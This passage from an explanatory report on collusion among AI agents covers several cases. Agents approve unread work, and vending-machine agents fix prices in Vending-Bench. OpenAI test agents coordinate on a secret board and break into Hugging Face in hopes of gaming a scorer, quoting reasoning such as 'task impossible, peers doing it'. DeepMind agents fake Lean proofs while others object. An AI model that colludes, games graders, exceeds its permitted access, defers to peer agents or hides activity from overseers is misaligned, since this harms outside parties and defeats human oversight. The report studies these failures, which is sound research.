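If the reward continued, most newcomers soon learned to approve unverified work too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs where one experienced colluder remained, but in only 2 of 15 where both agents were new. Replacing an agent with a different model didn't prevent collusion from returning. Across all mixed pairs, it returned in 69 of 90 runs.

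Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion, but deleting part of their memories often didn't. When only the record of past conversations was deleted, collusion stopped for GPT-6-Luna, fell to 45% for Gemini and stayed at 100% for DeepSeek.

The other reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono told colluding agents that complete logs could now be sent, and gave them faulty work to check, they approved only 2 of 135 pieces. It seems they still cared whether the work was right, but Cahyono thinks they had come to accept a summary as good enough evidence.

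A further test supports this explanation over habit. Agents that had mostly rejected work began approving it as soon as a new rule allowed them to rely on summaries. If they had been acting out of habit, they would have kept rejecting it.

Cahyono selected only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is in general. The experiment also used only one type of task, and the agents kept a full transcript. Agents that remember only a summary might behave differently.

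Luo and colleagues tried changing the agents themselves. Their first problem was that punishing mistakes works poorly when most of the work is good. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, wrongly rejecting good work costs 1 point, and approving faulty work costs 1 + λ. An agent without the log still does better by approving if its partner is right more often than

(2 + λ) / (4 + λ)

If the partner is right 87% of the time, λ has to be above 11 to change that, and higher still as agents become more competent.

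They therefore trained Qwen3.6-27B to base its verdicts on evidence. An agent lost a point for approving work without the log, even if the work was correct, and gained one for a correct verdict after receiving the log. Collusion fell from 65% of rounds to 1%, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent approved unverified work in 8.5% of its verdicts and the untrained agent in 69%. Because collusion requires both to approve, one trained agent was enough to prevent most of it.

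### Impossible rules and supplied opportunities

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the rule was impossible to satisfy, and a sensible employee who had to reject a colleague's good work every day might also start ignoring it. Cahyono accepts that relying on a summary was a reasonable adaptation at first, but is more troubled that agents kept doing so after the reward stopped.

The impossible rule is only part of the explanation, because agents sometimes skip checks they could make. Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could send the complete log. Untrained agents still approved work without it in 35% of their verdicts, even when the researchers ignored small formatting differences.

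Real organisations also have rules like this. A reviewer may have to read every line of a change that is too long to read in the time available, and be judged on how quickly she approves good work. The experiments help predict what agents do in that position, but not how often they will be in it.

The private channels and secret tools raise a similar problem, because Zeng and Rudzicz's acceptance rates describe what agents do after someone offers them a way to collude, not how often they would look for one. That limits what we can conclude from a high rate, but it makes a negative result more convincing. In *Colosseum*, agents were given a private channel and still showed no reliable gain from it. Agents can also create a channel themselves, as they did in OpenAI's security tests in July 2026.

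### Price cartels among simulated vending machines

In simulated markets, agents have formed cartels using only ordinary email. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a benchmark called Vending-Bench in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. In its Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, they can email, trade with and send money to each other. The benchmark scores only the final bank balance, so it rewards a successful cartel and doesn't count customers' losses.

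Suppose two sellers buy water for $1 a bottle. At a competitive price of $1.50, they sell 100 bottles together and each makes $25. If they agree to charge $2, they sell 60 bottles and each makes $30. The 60 remaining buyers pay $30 more in total, and the 40 who no longer buy lose about $10 in value. The sellers gain $10 in total and the customers lose about $40, which meets the test for subgroup defection if customers count as part of the market.

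The agreement also gives each seller a reason to cheat. A seller that cuts its price to $1.90 could sell 68 bottles and make about $61, more than twice its share under the cartel.

Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated with one rival to fix the price of bottled water, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that the newer model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and found no sign of the deception they had shown.

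Models differed in their willingness to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes five Arena runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed it. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5, which finished behind both other models, wrote in its reasoning that the plan was technically collusion and risky but could pay off.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed under human pseudonyms in a simulated vending competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times gives $11,182 for Opus 5, but that figure comes from the version without competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol may have gained by breaking its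 own agreement, but one round is not enough to tell whether that is why it won.

These results come from a few runs, and the rivals changed from one to the next. A model that joins a cartel with one set of competitors might not find a willing partner among others. Still, the results suggest that agents can start fixing prices without being prompted to. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes the same behaviour in a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers, whose instructions explained how to send messages and said that they could stay silent.

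Cahyono also tried to test whether collusion persists after its cause is gone in two simulated markets, but neither test gave a usable result because new agents didn't reliably start out competing. In the work-checking game, new agents began by following the rule, so wiping agents' memories got them to follow it again. Wiping memories might not help in a market where new agents already tend to cooperate on prices.

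## AI agents that coordinated against the rules of their tests in 2026

The price cartels and unread logs existed only in simulations, where researchers had supplied most of the opportunities to collude. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to work alone found one another, divided up the work and broke into a real company's systems. In September, Google DeepMind published an experiment in which agents with approved ways to communicate also cheated, but most of those that noticed the cheating refused to join in.

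### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a target program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. It attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. About 95% of the agents involved ran on that model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

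The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. This was far more than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that the model often adopted the agents' viewpoint and may have described their motives too charitably.

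Several sources together give this sequence:

- In May, agents were already using an internal system to communicate in unexpected ways, according to OpenAI's technical report.
- In mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers to a different task on a German wiki. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, puts the number of posts at 18,000.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the internal system. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the agents' messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July.
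- Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where others could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became the main message board.
- On 9 July, another agent with the same task and a larger budget took over the first one's notes and began assigning work to others.
- On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials.
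- Early on 11 July, the same agent gained access to private data. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects, and by the afternoon roughly 700 were taking part in the attack.
- Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

About 1,200 agents used the board in that period and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed several earlier signs of trouble and failed to act on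 them.

### What the agents wanted

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR's later investigation found that, within hours of the board's first message, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't just submit the flag, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They searched Hugging Face hoping to find clues about how the scorer worked.

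METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Carry out work another agent had assigned | 25 |
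| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help peers or return favours | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to focus mainly on the scorer and 30% on solutions or records, so Fortune's account may be right for a sizeable minority. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had never set up the check they feared. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out, so the attack couldn't gain them anything. In terms of the test for subgroup defection, B was zero, and the agents lost along with OpenAI and Hugging Face. But the attack was still an attempt at subgroup defection, because the agents expected to find a way of cheating that would help hundreds of them, and several recognised that getting it meant attacking somebody else's systems.

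### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the agents on the message board failed their own tasks to help others, which Chen's point-sharing games couldn't test. They volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs or make their tasks impossible to complete, so that the other agents could learn from the results. METR found several agents whose runs ended this way.

The volunteers often sacrificed less than it sounds. The coordinator sent recruiters to find agents with little time left, and many volunteers also believed they had disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early. One volunteer with a very large budget left agreed to end its run after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

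Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain 3 in total. A completely selfish agent would refuse, but one that valued another agent's success at more than 1/150 of its own would accept.

Some agents were reluctant to take such risks. The agent that invented one type of experiment cancelled its own shortly before finishing because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others. Another tried to postpone a test it had promised to run, but agreed to go ahead after a recruiter reminded it of its promise. Still, METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

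The agents also developed rules for dealing with one another. They named owners for shared projects, asked others to hold off, and gave them time to veto a plan. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. Another vetoed the email because it would have meant manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

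### Following peers, and staying out

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

That line shows one agent using its peers' conduct as a justification, but it doesn't show how many others did the same. METR's list of reasons has no category for this justification, and only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping or repaying their peers.

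METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. After one of them showed that it could read Hugging Face's files, the share taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. The agents may have been following the crowd, as agents did in Chen's conformity experiments. But they learned from the same messages that others were attacking and that the attack worked, so they may have joined only because it worked.

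Fewer than 53 of those 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and little is known about them. METR quotes one that saw another agent's uploads, judged them malicious and decided to avoid the attack. Another kept using stolen credentials but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A few agents on the board were concentrating on their own tasks, so we can't assume that everyone who stayed out objected.

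Another 500 or so of the 1,200 agents took no part in the attack. Most of them had probably finished before the afternoon of 11 July or arrived after it, rather than refused, since the great majority of the agents using the board that afternoon were involved.

METR found no agent that alerted a human, though its search found between three and six that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

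### A cheat spreads through a mathematics test

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues, describes 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's researchers gave the agents a message board from the start and 71 mathematical problems to solve, from easy exercises to open conjectures. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

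According to the technology site tbreak, the agents all shared the same underlying model and core instructions, but each had a different mathematical persona. The researchers presented them as peers at a scientific conference. They could post publicly, message each other privately, send complaints to the organisers and read a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that any attempt would earn no credit.

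The agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then an agent called prover-theta discovered that the grader only checked that a theorem's wording was intact and that the file ran. An agent could therefore make an unsolved conjecture trivially true by changing what its symbols meant. Other agents who consulted the library for good techniques found the fake proofs and worked out how to make their own. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted fake proofs for all 34 remaining problems.

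The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* gives the number of agents in each group:

| Response | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used the cheat without hesitation | 9 |
| Resisted at first, then used it | 5 |
| Refused and tried to stop it | 24 |
| Never noticed | 62 |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 24 (63%) refused to use it. The researchers saw a similar division in other runs.

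The five agents that changed their minds could see that cheating carried no penalty. One decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others repeatedly lost problems to fake proofs while still working on real ones. Each problem closed permanently once it had an accepted solution, so agents still working on it could no longer get credit.

The objectors had no instructions to police the others. Prover-beta examined the suspicious proofs, told three peers that they were fake, asked the organisers to disqualify the cheaters, and stopped proving theorems until somebody restored fair conditions. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw with a private test, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and quit. Several objectors and some of the agents that had cheated proposed fixes for the grader.

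### Why the complaints achieved little

The agents believed they were sending their complaints to the organisers, but the researchers read them only after the experiment had ended. Clark notes that the objectors also couldn't dispute a result, remove a fake proof from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

A boycott didn't help because the cheaters needed nothing from the honest agents. Workers on strike can put pressure on an employer who depends on them, but an agent that stopped proving theorems left more of the problems to its rivals. The agents could respond to a fake proof only with words, whereas battalions on the Western Front could answer a breach of the truce with heavier fire.

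Their warnings also came too late for many of the others. According to extracts from the paper that skybrian posted on a forum, the 62 unaware agents were absorbed in long proofs until no problems were left to solve. Some then kept waiting for new problems, and others left, assuming the work was finished.

Paglieri and his colleagues call the result "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", according to tbreak. That seems right about the 24 objectors, but the 14 cheaters had read the same rule and broken it. The weak institution probably affected both groups, since nobody acted on the objectors' complaints and five agents started cheating after seeing that nobody enforced the rule.

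### Why the two groups behaved differently

The two cases differ in several ways that could have affected how many agents went along with the rule-breaking:

| | Hugging Face incident | DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share that took part | Over 90% of 533 agents already on the board | 14 of the 38 that knew |
| Complaints to humans | None found | Several |
| Way of communicating | Unauthorised board | Approved board, messages and library |
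| Way to reach the organisers | None the agents knew of | Complaint channel, unread during the run |
| What a successful cheat did for other agents | Might help them pass | Took a problem away from them |
| Main model | OpenAI research model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

DeepMind's researchers argue that the library that spread the cheat also let honest agents discover it, and that banning communication encourages agents to create hidden channels. The Indian Express reports that they recommend developers provide attractive, structured channels that people can monitor.

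But visibility among the agents can't explain the difference by itself, because every agent on the secret board could also read the others' posts. DeepMind's channels were also legitimate and appeared to reach the organisers. An agent that used the secret board had already broken a rule and had no obvious person to tell. The experiment had no comparison group without approved channels, so it can't show whether such a group would have objected less.

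The tasks probably mattered more. In DeepMind's experiment, every fake proof took a problem from agents that were working honestly, so some of the victims could see what was happening and had a reason to protest. On the secret board, a cheat discovered by one agent might have helped all the others, and the victims, OpenAI and Hugging Face, weren't there to object. This doesn't explain everything, because the agents that objected in DeepMind's experiment also condemned the proofs for being false.

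Selection may also explain much of the gap. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the secret board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents would be more willing to join an attack. If DeepMind's library had been open only to agents already looking for a shortcut, far fewer than 24 objectors might have learned of the cheat.

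The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how OpenAI's agents in general would have behaved. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of OpenAI's agents. That is a smaller share than the 14% that cheated in DeepMind's experiment, but it doesn't measure how honest OpenAI's agents were, because most of them never learned of the attack.

Nearly all the agents that found the board were copies of one model, and many had ended up there because their task was impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. So these agents weren't a separate, less honest kind, and another copy might have gone looking for a cheat too if it had received one of those tasks.

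### Deference learned in training

Developers train some models to work as subagents, each doing the part of a large job that a lead agent, or orchestrator, assigns to it. A model trained this way learns that following another agent's instructions leads to reward. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to each other. Messages on the board often looked like assignments from an orchestrator, although no one had put any agent in charge of it.

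Some of METR's evidence fits the explanation that agents joined out of deference. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. One agent reasoned about a risky experiment: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." But only 25 of the 100 agents METR classified gave an assignment or division of labour as a reason for joining the attack. Deference also doesn't explain why the first agents created the board, since no one had told them to.

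Anderson describes related behaviour in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across runs that were supposed to be separate. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but this is unconfirmed. The coordination would worry him less if this training largely explained it than if the agents had learned to coordinate as a general way to earn rewards.

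A developer could test OpenAI's explanation by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they have worked under an orchestrator, then showing both the same messages from unknown agents. METR could not investigate how training had affected the agents because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. It is also unclear how much safety training the research model had received, so its readiness to attack may have had other causes.

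### One policy run many times

When hundreds of copies of a model take the same side, they may be cooperating, or each may just be doing what that model does in that situation. In AI research, a policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Copies with the same policy can act alike without agreeing to do so or even knowing about one another.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of AI agents acting alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their version of the code. In a pricing game, agents matched one another's prices to the penny without exchanging messages, although they could see each other's public listings. Acting alike does not guarantee cooperation, since in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at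 the same time, which lowered their rewards.

Anderson argues that failures among copies are likely to be correlated. One agent may pass a bad idea to the others, or they may all react the same way to something in their surroundings, such as an impossible task. Correlation makes large failures much more likely, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5% chance of deciding that an attack is acceptable. If they decide independently, about five will attack, and the chance of twenty or more attacking is below one in a million. If they always decide alike, there is a 5% chance that all 100 attack, and otherwise none do.

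Correlation also makes secrets easier to keep. Fifty human plotters who each had an independent 5% chance of talking would keep their secret 8% of the time, while fifty copies that always decide alike would keep it 95% of the time. If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so was less than one in a thousand. METR found no such alert, so the individual chance was far below 1%, the decisions were linked, or METR missed an alert.

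Copies can also make fines less effective. In the token game, group B's remaining protection against a joint move was that each member of group A was tempted to stay behind while the other two moved. If the three are copies that always choose alike, none can stay behind alone, so a policy that maximizes payoff will have all three break the agreement.

In practice, copies of a model don't always make the same choices. DeepMind's agents shared a model and most of their instructions, yet some cheated and others reported them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same Claude model had conflicting goals, because they had to convert one program into three different languages. They took each other for saboteurs and began sabotaging one another's work, although 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

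The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed signs of both cooperation and a common policy. They set up two message boards independently, five hours apart, and twice came up with the idea of personal mailboxes, as one might expect of copies facing the same problem. But they also divided up work, kept promises and took risks for one another, and METR believes they achieved things that even a long-lived agent could not have done alone. They behaved like a cooperating subgroup that was unusually easy to assemble because its members tended to see a situation the same way.

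Researchers could separate the two explanations by recreating the choice on 11 July in a simulation and changing only what agents learn about their peers. The results might look like this:

| What the agent learns | Share that joins if peers don't matter | Share that joins if agents follow peers |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works | 90% | 20% |
| The attack works and peers are taking part | 90% | 90% |
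| The attack works but peers are refusing | 90% | 5% |

The second pattern would show that the agents influence one another, but agents can imitate one another without cooperating. To test for cooperation, the researchers would also have to vary whether an agent's help was useful to the others. If agents took the same risks when nobody could benefit, they would just be following instructions or habit. Replacing some of the peers with other companies' models would show whether agents' willingness to help depends on their peers being copies of the same model.

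METR couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and is publicly available, so researchers could at least try the test on it.

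## What the cases share, where they differ, and when defiance does good

The fruit pickers, the infantrymen and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were very different groups, but all three cooperated in ways that the people in charge had not intended. Comparing them with the other cases helps to show which conditions a subgroup needs in order to defect.

| Case | What bound the subgroup | How it enforced cooperation | What outsiders could see | Who bore the loss | What ended it |
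|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickers who slowed down | Friendship, and pay that fell if others sped up | Watching each other's pace | Low output | The farm | Piece rates |
| Managers who helped friends | Friendship | Perhaps by returning favours | Output, but not who got help | The farm and other pickers | A bonus for output |
| Trench truces | Mutual safety | Reprisals | Gunfire, but not its purpose | The generals' war plan | Raids |
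| Officers in Manchuria | Shared aims | Little need, as superiors forgave them | The advance, but not who planned the explosion | China, and later Japan | Japan's defeat in 1945 |
| Qubic's miners | Bonuses | Central control of blocks | Announcements and orphaned blocks | Other miners, users and Qubic | Qubic's move to Dogecoin |
| Agents that approved unread work | Rewards and a shared view of the rule | None needed | Approvals and private notes | The principal, if anyone | Wiped memories, or logs that agents could send |
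| Vending-machine price cartels | Higher profits | Nothing reliable | Prices and emails | Customers | In one case, a member's price cut |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Hope of passing a test | Promises and reminders | An attack by unknown parties | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Unknown for many, a lockout for the rest |
| Agents that faked proofs | A shared method, but not shared credit | None | Fake proofs in a common library | Honest agents | No problems left to solve |

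The agents that faked proofs barely count as a subgroup, because they copied one another's methods while competing for the same credit.

### What a subgroup can do without

In each case, the people who could have stopped the subgroup either couldn't tell who was responsible or had no easy way to respond. Secrecy can cause this, but it isn't necessary. Qubic advertised its campaign, and the cabinet in Tokyo knew which army was advancing through Manchuria.

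Communication isn't necessary either. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes tacit collusion, in which firms cooperate by watching and matching each other's moves. The trench truces that lasted worked much the same way. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion as requiring communication, but counts implicit communication, so the disagreement is partly about what "communication" means.

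That definition still leaves out agents that reach the same decision separately, as many pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents did when they ignored the rule about logs. Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause can make agents' choices correlated even if they exchange no messages. Agents that are copies of one model share such a cause.

Hostility towards the people who bore the losses played little part, except perhaps in Manchuria. The soldiers who kept the truces were friendlier to the enemy than to their own staff officers, and the farm's managers had nothing against the pickers they neglected. Affection wasn't essential either, since Qubic secured its miners' cooperation by paying them. Most of these subgroups needed only to care too little about the losses or not notice them.

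Members had to police one another only when they could gain by cheating on their partners. This is why the truces relied on reprisals. One of the vending cartels had no threat of reprisal, and the member that had proposed a minimum price soon sold below it.

As far as anyone knows, none of these cases ended through orders and complaints alone. Some ended when the authority changed what it paid for or began to count something that members couldn't fake. Others ended when somebody removed the means of cooperating, for example by wiping the agents' memories. The table can't be used to estimate how often subgroups defect, because historians and researchers chose or created these cases to be instructive.

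### Three standards of harm

Soldiers who stop shooting, workers who strike and employees who expose wrongdoing all cooperate against a larger body. They may disobey its authority, or lower the total welfare of its members or of everyone affected. These are three different standards of harm, and an action can be harmful by one but not another.

Suppose three employees reveal that their factory is polluting a river. Cleaning it up costs the firm £10 million, the three lose £300,000 in wages, and people downstream avoid £25 million of damage. The employees have broken their duty of confidentiality, and the firm and its staff are £10.3 million worse off, but everyone together is £14.7 million better off. Even if we count only gains and losses within the firm, the three don't fit the definition of a defecting subgroup, because they lose money by speaking out.

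| Action | Authority's orders | Total welfare of members | Welfare of everyone affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing the pollution | Breach | Harm | Benefit |
| Trench truce | Breach | Lives saved, but perhaps a weaker army | Benefit, unless it prolongs the war |
| Strike for higher pay | Often a breach | Harm in money, perhaps not in welfare | The same, plus any loss to customers |
| Cartel of every seller in a market | No breach if nobody forbids it | Benefit, if only sellers are members | Harm |
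| Seizure of Manchuria | Breach, then partly approved | Harm to Japan in the long run | Harm |

The truces are hard to judge because nobody knows how they affected the length of the war. Suppose quiet sectors save 50,000 lives on both sides combined, while the war kills 5,000 people a day. The truces then do more harm than good if they lengthen the war by more than ten days.

Strikes raise a different problem, because higher pay only moves money from the firm to its workers. Suppose workers win £100,000 in higher pay after losing £20,000 in wages during the strike, the firm loses another £30,000 in profit, and customers lose £10,000. The workers and the firm together lose £50,000, and the total loss is £60,000. But if a pound matters twice as much to the workers as to everyone else, their net gain of £80,000 counts as £160,000, which outweighs the £140,000 that the firm and its customers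 lose.

It is easier to check whether a subgroup followed orders than whether it improved welfare, because nobody has to estimate lives or pounds. But orders can conflict or change after the event, as they did in Japan, and they can forbid useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents that did each other favours outside the intended workflow. When researchers told them to send requests only to an administrator, they stopped directly asking the agents that owned the resources, but the owners still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel. The favours ended when researchers told agents to edit only what their own task required, and the owners still completed all their own tasks. If orders are the standard, every such favour is a breach, even one that saves the principal time.

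Researchers use different standards for AI collusion. Nakamura and colleagues ask whether a coalition pushes the result away from the designer's goal, so an agent could break a rule without colluding if it still served that goal. Zeng and Rudzicz ask whether the coalition harms other players. In the game Cleanup, for example, colluders can agree not to freeze each other and leave the rest to clean the river for everyone.

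*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* lets the platform's operator decide which actions are harmful, whether to other agents or to outsiders. It argues that the Hugging Face attack left no agent worse off and that what mattered was the harm to Hugging Face. METR did find agents whose runs ended because they had helped others, but the harm to Hugging Face is still what mattered. However, the operator may be the wrongdoer, and agents that expose it would then count as colluders.

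The welfare of everyone affected seems the best standard for judging an action afterwards. Using it to justify defiance in advance is riskier, because subgroups tend to overrate their own causes. The officers in Manchuria, for example, thought they were serving Japan. If mistaken defiance does three times as much harm as justified defiance does good, members have to be right more than 75% of the time for defiance to do more good than harm on average.

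Refusing to take part, or reporting what others are doing, is usually easier to reverse than acting without permission. Soldiers who hold their fire can start shooting again the next morning, whereas the cabinet never undid the seizure of Manchuria. This is a reason to give people and AI agents more freedom to refuse and report than to act without permission. But a refusal can also do lasting damage, as when firefighters walk out during a fire.

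### Whether everyone gains when cooperators do

If cooperation can do this much harm, it isn't obvious that people should want to get better at it. Dafoe and colleagues propose as a baseline that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. They support this with two theoretical arguments and one from history, but don't settle when the harm would outweigh the good.

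They start from the fact that cooperation, by definition, benefits those who cooperate. Harm to outsiders is a second-order effect, and they find it plausible that the direct gains will often exceed this harm when skill at cooperating is widely shared.

Bargaining between two parties gives this some support. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents acting as buyers and sellers reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Before losses from delay were counted, flagship models captured 98.9% of the possible gains, mid-tier models 96.4% and the weakest tier 91.0%. But the agents needed about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and with delay included they lost about a third of the possible gains. These scores also exclude any effect on people outside the bargain.

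A second-order effect can also be larger than the first-order one, as it was when the farm's managers favoured their friends over better pickers. *CoopEval* (2026), which benchmarks ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, similarly warns that cooperation between agents that disregard others can lower collective welfare.

Spreading skill at cooperating widely doesn't always solve this. Two groups that cooperate equally well can both end up worse off, as in Fujimoto and colleagues' contest over a fixed resource, where the groups' cooperation produced nothing.

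More sophisticated agents can also do worse at sharing something scarce. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource. An agent scored a point for using it when there was room or for staying away when there wasn't. When only one agent could use the resource at a time, agents that learned and formed groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, yet one type of agent won 84.2% of the time.

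With so many overloads, these winners must have got about 90% or more of their wins by staying away, so they weren't exploiting the others. The comparison with simpler agents isn't quite fair either, because Johnson set the simplest agents' chance of trying equal to the capacity per agent, which builds in knowledge that the learning agents lacked. With room for one, that setting gives an overload in only about 26% of rounds. The models were also tiny, and separate software formed the groups. Grouping reduced overloads when the resource was scarce, because it limited how many agents tried at once. The study is better evidence that skilled agents can fail to coordinate than that loyal subgroups cause the failure.

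### Whether coercive skills cancel out

Many skills that help people cooperate also help them coerce others. Understanding what someone fears, for example, is useful for making an attractive offer or an effective threat. When everyone gets better at these skills, the gains from cooperation add up, but Dafoe and colleagues expect the coercive uses largely to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same chance of winning.

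This argument holds only if the improvement is fairly equal. In December 2025, Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the company also ran two versions in which each of the 69 participants had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12.

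The participants hardly noticed, rating deals by the two models almost identically for fairness, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

This was friendly bargaining without threats, and a different price only moves money between buyer and seller. But people who don't realise they're losing have no reason to seek a better agent, so the gap may not close by itself. Hammond and colleagues add that the gap could widen if agents perform better when their owners pay for more computation.

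Some harms don't cancel out even between equals, as when mining pools sabotage each other and both can lose. Dafoe and colleagues accept that their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive skills, they rely partly on deterrence, pointing out that leaders with nuclear weapons have become much less aggressive towards each other.

Deterrence works only if victims know whom to retaliate against. A sabotaged mining pool often doesn't know who is responsible, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before it knew who was behind it. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI improves cyberattacks faster than defences, this kind of conflict could become cheaper, more common and perhaps harder to detect.

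### Whether cooperation tends to grow

Dafoe and colleagues argue from history that larger cooperative units have tended to do better than smaller parasitic or rival ones. They cite the evolution of single cells into organisms and of tribes into cities and states, and infer that greater cooperative skill will plausibly favour larger and more inclusive groups.

The pattern is real, but it shows which units survived, not whether their members or neighbours were better off. A state can grow by trading with its neighbours or by conquering them. Dafoe and colleagues themselves suggest that competition between groups drove these transitions, and in Choi and Bowles's simulation that competition was war. In Fujimoto and colleagues' contest, a much larger group had no interest in a truce.

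Cooperation can also stay inside a group indefinitely. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) models agents that cooperate with members of their own group and defect against everyone else. If only a fifth of an agent's encounters are with insiders, it cooperates fully within its group but in 20% of encounters overall. The model also allows cooperation to spread gradually to selected outside groups, so larger cooperative units can form but don't have to.

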